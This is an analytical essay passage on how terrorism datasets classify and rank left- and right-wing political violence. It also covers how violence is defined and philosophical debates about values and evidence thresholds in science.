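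Both institutes put incels ("involuntary celibates", men in a largely misogynistic online subculture) on the right. Nowrasteh does so because their beliefs are anti-feminist and favour hierarchy. The Washington Examiner replies with a 2022 University of Texas survey in which 44.7% of incels called themselves left-leaning and 38.9% right-leaning. Nowrasteh classifies incels by their beliefs, while the newspaper goes by how they describe their own politics, and the survey can't show which method is better. The Cato data include only a few incel killers, so reclassifying them barely changes the totals.

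How analysts classify black nationalism makes more difference. CSIS counts it as left-wing, and Nowrasteh does the same with black supremacy, although both count white supremacy as right-wing. One could argue that every ideology of racial superiority belongs in the same category. A related question is how to classify attacks on police. Nowrasteh attributes most of them to the left, and 10 of the 13 victims in CSIS's count of left-wing killings were police officers. If an analyst put ambushes of police in a separate category, CSIS's left-wing total for the decade would fall to three.

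The CSIS count leaves out some attacks on property that people associate with the left and some that they associate with the right. More than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and facilities took place between January and April 2025, while the company's head, Elon Musk, was working for the Trump administration. CSIS classed them as economic vandalism and excluded them, although prosecutors sought terrorism enhancements in some cases. Yousef (2025), in *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising*, asked Byman about this. He said the analysts had focused on risk to life, so they would not count a swastika on a synagogue either.

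The rule has exceptions. CSIS counted six firebombings of anti-abortion centres and offices in 2022, even though the attackers chose empty buildings at night. Byman and McCabe say they include serious property attacks when an issue's violent history makes such attacks an implicit threat to kill. According to Yousef, they also counted the burning of 11 New York police cars in June 2025. ISD excluded the same fires because the cars were empty. Jacob Ware of the Council on Foreign Relations told Yousef that he might not have counted the police car fires but might have counted the Tesla attacks.

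The hardest case is the murder of two Israeli embassy staff outside the Capital Jewish Museum in Washington in May 2025. CSIS classed it as ethnonationalist, a category it has long used for violence on behalf of a particular people, so it counts as neither left-wing nor right-wing in the CSIS data. CSIS notes that opposition to Israel's actions in Gaza is traditionally, though not always, a left-wing position in the United States. ISD has a separate category for the Israel-Hamas conflict and associates two of the three 2025 incidents in that category with left-wing causes.

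Critics on the left can also point to a disputed case. In February 2025, a Wisconsin teenager who was active in neo-Nazi circles murdered his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Just Security argues that this fits most researchers' idea of far-right terrorism, and ISD lists it under white supremacy, but CSIS did not count it as right-wing terrorism.

The effect of these choices on the six-month comparison can be worked out by changing one at a time.

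| Change to the CSIS count | Left: incidents, deaths | Right: incidents, deaths | Reversal point (incidents per death) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 0 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Add 20 Tesla attacks to the left | 25, 0 | 1, 2 | 12 |
| Add the museum killings to the left | 6, 2 | 1, 2 | None |
| Add the Wisconsin murders to the right | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0.75 |
| Add both sets of killings | 6, 2 | 2, 4 | 2 |

If the museum killings are added to the left's count, the two sides have the same number of deaths but the left has more incidents, so it ranks worse under any positive weights. If only the Wisconsin murders are added, to the right's count, the right ranks worse for anyone who thinks a death is at least as bad as an incident. Adding both leaves the reversal point unchanged. A disagreement about how to classify one killer can therefore affect the ranking more than any plausible disagreement about the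 weights.

### The critics and the replies

In Just Security, Jensen and Cooter object mainly that five cases are too few to support a claim about a trend. They point out that earlier left-wing spikes, of eight incidents each in 2020 and 2022, were small compared with the more than 50 corresponding right-wing plots and attacks. They also accuse CSIS of applying its rules inconsistently, because it counted the woman who surrendered to police in Washington but not the Wisconsin murders, alleged plots against an Islamic centre in Arizona and synagogues in Massachusetts, or half a dozen school attacks and plots with neo-Nazi influences.

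Byman replies in Yousef's report that different coding would change the numbers but not the trends, which are a relative rise on the left and a large fall on the right. Right-wing incidents averaged about 20 a year from 2011 to 2024, then fell to one in six months, a drop Byman considers more striking than the left's increase. CSIS suggests that some right-wing extremists see less need for violence when the government shares their grievances, but calls such explanations speculative.

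Adding all the cases that Jensen and Cooter list would raise the right's total for the six months to about 12, slightly above the old average. But the same broader rule would also add cases to earlier years, so the right's total may still have fallen, and Byman may be right about the trends. That doesn't make the ranking for those six months reliable, because recoding a single attack can reverse it.

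Byman and McCabe later conceded much of the criticism. They wrote that a few borderline cases can shift apparent patterns when the numbers are low, and that reasonable people can disagree about whether the woman in Washington was carrying out a terrorist plot. They recommend publishing the rules and comparing several datasets. They also doubt that anyone can devise a single measure of "severity", since Kirk's murder had far greater political effects than mass shootings that killed dozens.

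The right-leaning Washington Examiner objects that the Cato data begin in 1975 and so omit the Weather Underground, a far-left group that bombed the Capitol in 1971 and the Pentagon in 1972. Nowrasteh answers that the group's bombs killed only three people, all members who blew themselves up while building one. The Black Liberation Army was deadlier, but the two groups together killed fewer than the 23 people a right-wing gunman murdered in El Paso in 2019. This is a good answer if deaths are the measure, but it doesn't address the newspaper's other complaint, that counting deaths hides this kind of violence. A count of bombings that began in 1965 could look very different.

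The newspaper also asks why Nowrasteh omits Darrell Brooks, who drove into a Christmas parade in Wisconsin in 2021 and killed six people. Brooks had posted anti-white messages, but under Nowrasteh's rule such opinions count only if they motivated the attack. Conservatives have reason to want that rule applied strictly, because it also removes killings from the right's total. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks antisemitism and extremism, attributed 76% of extremist-related murders to the right in a report that the Examiner criticises. The murders attributed to the right included deaths in a robbery and a custody dispute, because the suspects appeared to be white supremacists. The League was in effect counting killings by extremists whatever the motive, including those Nowrasteh would leave out because they were not committed for a cause.

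Cato's result has changed little with corrections to individual cases. After readers and scholars responded to the first version, Nowrasteh added or removed attackers responsible for 21 murders, which hardly changed each side's share. Attributing Brooks's six victims to the left would make the preferred totals 195 for the right and 74 for the left. Excluding the eight people Robert Aaron Long killed at Atlanta-area spas in 2021, another case the Examiner disputes, would lower the right's total to 187. Other datasets show a wider gap. A 2024 report from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, found 520 deaths from far-right attacks since 1990 and 78 from far-left ones, a ratio of 6.7 to 1.

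These sources might share a bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* cites a review that found terrorism journals had given left-wing violence proportionally less attention than jihadist violence. It also cites an argument that researchers built their categories around jihadists and the far right. Analysts using these categories could overlook some left-wing plots or fail to recognise a motive, but they are much less likely to have overlooked enough murders to close a gap of 99 deaths in ten years.

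### The rest of 2025 and 2026

Later figures, for all of 2025, make the comparison harder. CSIS counted 40 terrorist attacks and 31 deaths in the United States that year, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026), a summary of the institute's annual threat assessment. Anti-government extremism was the most common motive, largely because left-wing attacks on immigration authorities had increased. Islamist attacks were less frequent, but one man killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day, more than left-wing attackers killed in the decade that CSIS examined.

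ISD counted almost the same number of attacks, 39, but 50 deaths. Part of the difference probably comes from school attackers with no political aim, whom ISD includes and CSIS generally does not. ISD also counted 35 disrupted plots, and it associates seven of the 74 incidents with left-wing causes, up from two in 2024. It codes Kirk's murder mainly as "grievance-based" but includes it in the seven because the accused man seems to have wanted to silence an opponent of transgender rights. Byman calls the same murder "a very obvious example" of left-wing terrorism.

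ISD gives no total for the right, but its figures add up to four incidents, three involving white supremacy and one involving a mixture of anti-abortion and anti-LGBTQ beliefs. Two school attackers had engaged with neo-Nazi ideology, but ISD coded them as nihilists because their attacks did not seek to advance it. ISD put a man who fired at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in protest at COVID-19 vaccines in the grievance category, whereas Nowrasteh treats anti-vaccine ideology as right-wing. Moving those three incidents to the right would bring its total to seven, equal to the left's. The motives behind another 32 incidents were unknown or too confused to code, and that number is much larger than any lead ISD's figures seem to give either side.

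A broader definition changes the picture again. The Terrorism and Targeted Violence dataset, which the University of Maryland ran until the government ended its funding, lists 154 plots and attacks for the first half of 2025. Just Security reports that at least 20 of them targeted immigration officers or facilities and 13 targeted people protesting against the administration. Jensen and Cooter say that one could classify the first group as far-left and the second as far-right, but only after examining each attacker's motives.

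Whether 2025 began a lasting change is still uncertain. RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond* quotes the terrorism scholar Jessica Davis as saying that it might be a turning point but that it was "too soon to say". By June 2026, WaterISAC had recorded at least four violent extremist attacks in the United States since the war with Iran began in February. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) finds "no clear paramount threat" and attributes the danger inside the country mainly to loose networks and people acting alone, often with "niche or blended ideologies". Even after the three reassignments, the left and the right together account for only 14 of ISD's 74 incidents in 2025, or about one in five.

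## Words that describe and judge at once

The disputes over burnt Teslas and empty police cars showed that analysts have to decide what "violence" covers before they can count it. This is difficult partly because the word both describes an act, for instance as a use of force, and usually implies criticism of whoever did it. Someone who hesitates to call burning a car "violence" may doubt the description, the criticism or both.

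Philosophers call concepts that describe and evaluate at once thick concepts. The idea is best known from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include treachery, brutality and courage. Williams wrote that these concepts seem to express "a union of fact and value". They are "world-guided", because what happened determines whether an act was brutal. They are also "action-guiding", because someone who sees that an act would be brutal usually has a reason not to do it. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", carry much less description, so a person who hears only that an act was wrong knows almost nothing about what it was like.

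### Whether the judgment can be separated from the description

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that thick terms could be divided into a description that settles which acts the term applies to and a separate judgment that one ought or ought not to do them. If they can be, analysts could count cases using the description alone and leave the judging to readers.

Williams objected that this would require a neutral word for exactly the same acts, and that such a word may not exist. The interest a concept serves guides how people extend it to new cases. An outsider can learn to predict how a community uses a thick concept without sharing its values, but only by imagining how things look to people who do.

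Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, makes the same argument with "cruel". Suppose its descriptive part is "causing deep suffering". Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concludes that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym.

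Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without making value judgments. They deny that this makes description and evaluation inseparable, because the description can contain a simpler evaluation. On their analysis, cruelty is roughly causing something bad out of desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons were not cruel because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The debaucher was cruel because losing a great talent is bad.

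They also suggest that some thick concepts only partly specify what they describe. Someone who calls a distribution "just" is saying that something about its shape makes it good, without saying what. An egalitarian and someone who wants to reward merit can therefore use the same concept while disagreeing about which distributions are just.

This reply deals with Putnam's examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* likewise notes that Williams's kind of argument rules out a neutral equivalent for every thick concept, but does not show that description and evaluation are inseparable. Both sides accept that people who apply the word "cruel" have to decide what is bad for others, and this matters more to someone answering a ranking question than whether the evaluation is fused with the description or embedded in it.

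"Violence" is less clearly a thick concept than "cruelty". Storms and rugby tackles can be violent without anyone doing wrong, and many people think some violence between humans is justified. But Putnam's discussion of "rude" suggests how "violent" can still carry criticism. "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying, while "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not, because rudeness counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. "It is sometimes right to be violent" is worth saying for the same reason. Philosophers could still argue about whether the criticism is part of the word's meaning or only of how people use it, but readers of the question to Grok about the left and the right would have heard the criticism in either case.

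### Mixed claims and the conditional alternative

Thick concepts also appear in scientific findings. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this with data, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning. A claim that one political side is more violent is also mixed if defining violence requires a value judgment. It would still be mixed if everyone agreed about the evidence, so how much evidence it needs is a separate question.

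Alexandrova describes two dangers. Researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. She reports that a UK Treasury economist remarked, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

One remedy is to put the definition into the claim. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), distinguished estimating how far something fits a standard from appraising it by a standard one endorses. A doctor can estimate how closely a patient's blood fits the definition of anaemia without judging whether anaemia is bad. Alexandrova suggests that a follower of Nagel would turn mixed claims into conditionals, such as "if violence means physical injury, then men are more violent towards their partners than women are". People can accept that sentence whatever they think violence really is.

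Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what comes after the "if". Researchers could use the community's own definition, but communities disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement is itself a value judgment. They couldn't test every definition, because there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. She thinks Nagel's followers would most likely prefer the remaining option, which is to let philosophers or democratic decision-makers choose. But value judgments keep arising during the research, for example when psychologists decide what counts as unhealthy parental involvement. Researchers also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew how institutions had affected orphans, and Alexandrova thinks a strict division of labour would waste such knowledge.

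Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers each objection. Researchers could adopt the majority's definition, or report how many people hold each definition, without bringing in their own values. They could also pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. On the division of labour, Peters argues that philosophers and officials would be doing their own job badly if they ignored what psychologists had learned about orphans. Peters adds that conditionals guard against both of Alexandrova's dangers. Researchers who state their definition in the conclusion are unlikely to overlook it, and they don't impose it on anyone if they never call it the best.

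Peters is right that restating a mixed claim as a conditional need not lose any knowledge, since readers who reject the definition can still learn from the finding and see exactly what they reject. But this doesn't settle which definition the conditional should use. Peters accepts that a scientific elite could produce perfectly objective research on an obscure theory of well-being, even if people had moral grounds for criticising the arrangement. Someone who asks which group is more violent wants a definition that captures what matters, and choosing one takes the kind of judgment Alexandrova describes.

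The conditional also works best when people can apply the definition without making another value judgment. "If violence means physical injury" nearly meets this condition, but "if violence means the wrongful use of force" does not, because someone has to decide in every case whether the force was wrongful.

Alexandrova proposes that researchers who use mixed claims should state the value judgments in their methods, acknowledge the alternatives, and then check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. Sen's partial ordering similarly checks whether a ranking holds under rival weights. Some findings fail Alexandrova's check. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether it made them better off depended on the measure.

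Alexandrova's last rule is to consult the people concerned when a finding fails the check. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public to comment on its proposed measures of national well-being. Alexandrova would go further and have researchers, policymakers and people affected by the research discuss the options together, although she admits this would be expensive and might not work. Her first two rules fit well with Peters's conditionals. She and Peters disagree mainly about whether choosing the definition is part of the scientist's job.

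### Rival definitions of violence

The narrowest common definition of violence is physical force that injures people or could injure them. It is fairly easy to apply, but it leaves open whether to include threats, damage to property and force by the police. In "The Idea of Violence" (1986), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady distinguishes definitions of this kind from "legitimist" ones, which count only illegitimate force as violence. Under a legitimist definition, a rioter who strikes a police officer uses violence, but an officer who lawfully strikes a rioter uses only force. Both may cause the same injury, so calling only the rioter's act violence requires first deciding who was in the right.

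In "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence much more broadly, as whatever causes a gap between people's actual physical and mental condition and the one they could have reached. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but a death from it today is violence if the world has the means to prevent it. Violence in this sense doesn't require an attacker, and Galtung called it structural when it comes from the way a society is organised. He gave the example of a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance, and contrasted it with the personal violence of a husband who beats his wife.

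Galtung openly gave a value-based reason for this choice. If violence meant only deliberate bodily harm, a society could be at peace and still be deeply unacceptable. Coady replies that such a broad definition puts problems with different causes and remedies under one name. This is a reasonable objection to the word, but it doesn't affect how bad the harm is, since a person can refuse to call preventable tuberculosis "violence" and still think it worse than most assaults.

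Coercive control lies between these two ideas. The American sociologist Evan Stark used the term in *Coercive Control* (2007) for a pattern of intimidation, isolation and control over daily life that takes away a partner's freedom, often but not always alongside physical assault. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in intimate and family relationships a crime in 2015. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, which prosecutors can show by proving that the victim feared violence at least twice or suffered distress that substantially disrupted daily life. Parliament treated the behaviour as a serious harm without calling all of it violence.

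The same case can fall under one idea and not another:

| Case | Physical force? | Violence for Galtung? | Coercive control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner punches the other once in a quarrel | Yes | Yes | No |
| One partner controls the other's money, phone and friendships but never hits them | No | Yes, if it stunts the victim's life | Yes |
| People die of a disease that their country could easily treat | No | Yes | No |

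### Violence between partners

Research on couples shows how much the choice of measure can change a ranking of men and women. Many studies use the Conflict Tactics Scales, which the American sociologist Murray Straus published in 1979. Respondents report how often in the past year they and their partners committed each of a list of acts during disagreements, from slapping to using a knife or gun. In a 1975 national survey by Straus and colleagues, 12.1% of husbands and 11.6% of wives had committed at least one violent act.

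John Archer combined many such studies in "Sex Differences in Aggression Between Heterosexual Partners" (2000). Women were slightly more likely than men to have used physical aggression, by 0.05 standard deviations. Men were more likely to have injured their partners, by 0.15 standard deviations, and 62% of the injured were women. Intimate partners also killed more women than men in the US in 2021. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, they killed 34% of the 4,970 women murdered that year, or roughly 1,700, and about 6% of the 17,970 men, or roughly 1,100. Some of those men were killed by male partners.

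In Archer's results, women commit slightly more acts of violence against partners, and men cause more injuries. As a rough guide, the two differences would cancel out in a weighted sum if injuries had a quarter of the total weight. Anyone who gave injuries more weight than that would rank men as more violent. Most people probably would give them more, but someone who thinks that hitting a partner is wrong whatever the result might not.

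Critics of the scales say that counting acts alone is misleading. In "The Myth of Sexual Symmetry in Marital Violence" (1992), Russell Dobash and colleagues objected that the method ignores motives and consequences, so a shove in self-defence can count the same as an unprovoked one. Straus replied that an assault does not legally require an injury, and that counting only assaults that cause injury would leave out many by men as well. A 1996 revision added separate questions about injury, so researchers can report both acts and injuries, but it doesn't settle which of the two "violence" refers to.

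The sociologist Michael Johnson argued that the two sides were studying different things. Surveys of the general public mostly find what Johnson called situational couple violence, which arises from particular quarrels. Shelters and courts see more "intimate terrorism", in which assaults are part of a pattern of coercive control. In data from Pittsburgh, where wives described both partners' behaviour, Johnson attributed 56% of the situational violence to husbands but 97% of the intimate terrorism.

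This could explain much of the conflict between the studies, but the 97% comes from a sample that deliberately included women from shelters and courts. Elizabeth Bates and colleagues surveyed 1,104 students in 2014 and found no substantial difference between men and women in controlling behaviour. Students are a poor sample for finding the most severe abuse, so neither result gives a reliable figure for the whole population.

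### How people and language models apply the word

*On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models use the word "violence". An Italian radio programme asked its audience to label 22 scenarios as "violence", "non-violence" or "depend-on", meaning that it depended on the context. About 3,300 people responded to each scenario within 48 hours. The researchers gave the same scenarios and labels to 18 models and told them not to explain their answers. Two models failed to give valid labels, leaving 16 for analysis.

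Overall, people chose "violence" 72.3% of the time and the models chose it 71.9% of the time. This similarity hides large differences between scenarios, four of which appear here:

| Scenario | People who chose "violence" | Models that chose "violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting someone in private messages online | 91% | 50% |
| Insulting someone in public comments online | 91% | 50% |
| Protesters blocking a road to cars | 17% | 50% |
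| A TV host stopping a guest who is about to call for a group's physical elimination | 27% | 81% |

Stellato and colleagues suggest that the models may use a narrower idea of violence, centred on physical force. That fits the results for insults but not for the roadblock, which half the models called violence although the scenario mentions no attack on anyone. For the television scenario, the researchers suggest that the models responded to the violent content while people gave more weight to the interruption.

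People's own answers also did not follow a simple rule about insults. Only 45% chose "violence" when an audience member insulted a comedian during a show, and about as many said it depended. Respondents may have thought that comedians invite insults, in which case their view of who was to blame affected whether they applied the word. They may also have thought that a heckle does less harm than an insult online.

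The models often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.134. Given how often the models chose each label, this implies that two models picked at random agreed about 62% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. The models agreed more on the scenarios where people also agreed more.

These results provide little evidence about the assistants that most people use, because the researchers tested only small open models, with between about 1 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With only 16 models, a different answer from one of them changes a result by more than six percentage points. The human sample was large, but it consisted of people who followed a particular programme and chose to respond, and the researchers did not know their age, sex or education.

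The study's measure of how well each model matched people also needs careful interpretation. Two models labelled every scenario as violence and still matched the most common human answer 77% of the time, close to the best model's 82%. Both were among the eight models that labelled the roadblock as violence, so their answers there may not reflect any view about protest.

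## How much evidence is enough to make a claim about a group

People who agree on a definition of political violence can still disagree about whether a particular killing fits it, because evidence about a killer's motive is often incomplete. Analysts have to decide how sure they need to be before counting the case. Many philosophers think that this decision also depends on values, and that the same is true of accepting any scientific claim.

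Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment.

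Rudner compared two hypotheses from factory testing: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People would want much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

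The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. This risk exists even when the hypothesis is purely descriptive, so the argument does not depend on mixed claims. Under the argument, people can use values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but never as part of the evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the argument and agreed with Hempel that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

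### Calculating the threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let L1 be the cost of asserting it if it is false, and L2 the cost of staying silent if it is true. Suppose that the two correct choices, asserting a truth and staying silent about a falsehood, cost nothing. The expected cost of asserting the claim is then (1 − p)·L1, and the expected cost of silence is p·L2. Asserting is the better choice when

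(1 − p)·L1 < p·L2

which rearranges to

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Suppose selling a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe batch. The manufacturer should call the drug safe only if the probability that it is safe is above 999/1,000, or 99.9%. If selling defective buckles is three times as bad as throwing away good ones, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. A probability of 95% would be enough for the buckles but not for the drug.

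The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors, so high stakes do not always require more evidence. A false claim that a group is planning an attack could lead to violence against its members, which makes L1 high. But if the claim is true, silence could lead to just as many deaths. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, however bad they are. The formula also doesn't determine whose view of the harms to use, and members of the accused group may see them differently from the possible victims of the attack.

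### The case for leaving values to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the consequences of error matter but drew the opposite conclusion about what scientists should do. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its threshold will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, which people use for many different purposes.

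Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. In the formula, the laboratory supplies p, and the doctor and the vet each supply their own L1 and L2.

Jeffrey admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics books, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

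*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) avoids some of these difficulties by not requiring a number. The value-free ideal holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz says scientists can meet it by reporting a range, saying only that something is possible, or stating what follows from a particular assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, like the claims that coal burns and that plutonium is toxic. His example is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding and suggests a suitable kind of statement for each, so authors who know only the direction of a change need not estimate its size.

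The main reason for this care is that, in a democracy, citizens and their representatives should decide which risks a society takes. Scientists who build their own view of acceptable risk into a finding make part of that decision for them. Betz adds that people making private decisions would lose some autonomy if the findings they relied on were full of other people's moral assumptions. An analyst of political violence could follow this advice by reporting, for example, that one side certainly committed ten killings and may have committed four more. Readers could then decide how to treat the four uncertain cases.

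### Whether hedging removes the value judgment

Rudner had already considered the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, which also needs enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against the proposal. Rudner's argument is hard to answer logically, but the remaining risk is often small in practice, since reporting 80% when the evidence supports 82% will rarely do as much harm as calling the claim certain.

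Douglas made a similar reply in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), arguing that scientists still have to judge whether their assessment of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz responds that a sufficiently cautious claim leaves too little doubt to affect a decision. For example, scientists can be practically certain that they have not been able to refute a hypothesis, even when the hypothesis itself is very uncertain.

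Betz is right that such claims exist, but hedging can withhold something people need to know, and the resulting loss is L2 in the formula. "This chemical may cause cancer" is much safer to assert than "this chemical causes cancer", but much less useful to a regulator who has to set a limit. Betz acknowledges the concern that value-free advice could sometimes be socially harmful, and says it needs more study.

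Critics also doubt that the IPCC has escaped the problem. In response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel's authors still have to "translate" claims, such as when they use "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Authors who can't tell whether a probability is 64% or 68% have to choose whether to use the word, and overstating a danger has different consequences from understating it. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* similarly concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers have to make value judgments.

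Douglas's best evidence comes from choices that scientists make long before they state a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver in 1980 and 1990, and the three examinations gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted, and four votes out of seven decided the classification.

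A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Classifying them all as cancer may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. The 1990 examination led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally help, because any bias would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. But the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

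Betz would have the pathologists report the lowest and highest plausible counts. This works well for choices that analysts notice and can vary, but Douglas argues that policymakers never see many of these choices and so cannot apply their own values to them. Douglas also thinks that scientists, because people treat them as authorities, share responsibility for the harm their errors could foreseeably cause. Douglas accepts that social and moral values have no such role when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would affect nobody outside a narrow field such as the physics of atom beams.

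### How the Cato Institute treated doubtful killers

Alex Nowrasteh's research on terrorism for the Cato Institute used different thresholds of evidence for two different questions. In earlier papers on how much danger foreign-born terrorists posed to people in the United States, Nowrasteh counted anyone who was possibly a terrorist, because underestimating the danger seemed the worst mistake. Nowrasteh also already believed that foreign-born terrorism was not serious enough to justify restricting immigration, and wanted the method to be biased against that belief. If the danger still looked small with the doubtful cases included, nobody could say that leaving them out had produced the result.

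When he compared left-wing, right-wing and Islamist killers, Nowrasteh dropped this rule and aimed to count only attackers who were "definitely politically motivated". Readers of the earlier papers mostly wanted to know the annual chance of dying in an attack, but readers of the comparison care more about each ideology's share of the killings, and wrongly adding killers to one side could bias those shares.

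The formula shows why the two rules are consistent. In a study of danger, missing a terrorist might be four times as bad as wrongly including someone, so the threshold for counting a case would be 1/5, or 20%. In a comparison of ideologies, wrongly including someone might be nine times as bad as leaving out a real case, so the threshold would be 90%. A killer with a 50% chance of having had a political motive would therefore be counted in the first study but not the second.

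A strict rule can still favour one side if the doubtful cases are unevenly spread, as they were among the rats. Suppose one side has 100 definite killings and 40 doubtful ones, and the other has 50 definite and 5 doubtful. The strict rule gives a ratio of 2 to 1, and the inclusive rule gives about 2.5 to 1. Neither ratio is neutral, so publishing both would be more informative. In Cato's case the choice made little difference, since the errors that Nowrasteh blames on the old rule changed the total number of victims by less than 1%.

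Some doubtful cases remain in the data. Prosecutors accuse Rahmanullah Lakanwal, an Afghan immigrant, of shooting two National Guard members in Washington in November 2025 and allege that he shouted "Allahu Akbar". Nowrasteh found no public evidence of an ideology in Lakanwal's writings or affiliations, but provisionally classified him as an Islamist, predicting how the case might turn out. This classification is hard to reconcile with counting only definite cases.

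Thomas Crooks, who shot Donald Trump at a rally in 2024 and killed a spectator, left no explanation. Nowrasteh counts the attack as political because of its target but lists the ideology as unknown. In effect, counting the killing took less evidence than attributing it to a side. This is reasonable in a comparison of ideologies, because a killing listed as "unknown" adds to neither the left's total nor the right's.

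### Whether moral stakes affect belief itself

Rudner's argument is about accepting hypotheses, usually as a guide to action. Defenders of moral encroachment make the stronger claim that the moral stakes of a belief can affect whether a person is justified in holding it. On this view, a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one.

In "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019), the philosopher Rima Basu considers someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. Statistics seem to support the prediction. Basu argues that the belief can wrong the diner even if it turns out to be true, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them. Sarah Moss proposes in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that people forming beliefs about a person should often keep in mind that the person may be an exception to a statistical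 pattern. On her view, if the evidence doesn't rule that out, they don't know that the person fits the pattern, even if most members of the group fit it.

Critics think ordinary standards of evidence already explain what is wrong in such cases. In "Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment" (2018), Georgi Gardiner argues that beliefs like the one about the diner are typically a poor response to the evidence, so morality need not raise the standard. If the evidence were sufficient, rejecting the belief would mean ignoring a fact because it was unwelcome. In "Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment" (2021), James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson object that a higher standard for belief would not solve the problem, because someone who is 90% confident that the diner will tip badly, but stops short of believing it, seems to do the diner much the same wrong.

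These examples concern judgments about individuals. A claim that right-wing attackers killed more people than left-wing attackers over a decade is about a total. It implies almost nothing about any particular conservative, though true statements about groups can mislead people about individual members. Even if moral encroachment is false, Rudner's argument gives anyone who publishes such a claim a reason to consider the harm of being wrong.

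The more practical difficulty is applying the same standard to every group. An assistant would slant its answers if it repeated damaging claims about the right that were 70% likely to be true but required 95% for similar claims about the left, even if each answer seemed cautious or informative by itself. Someone could defend the difference by arguing that errors about one group do more harm, for instance because its members are more likely to suffer reprisals, but people on the two sides would probably disagree about that too.

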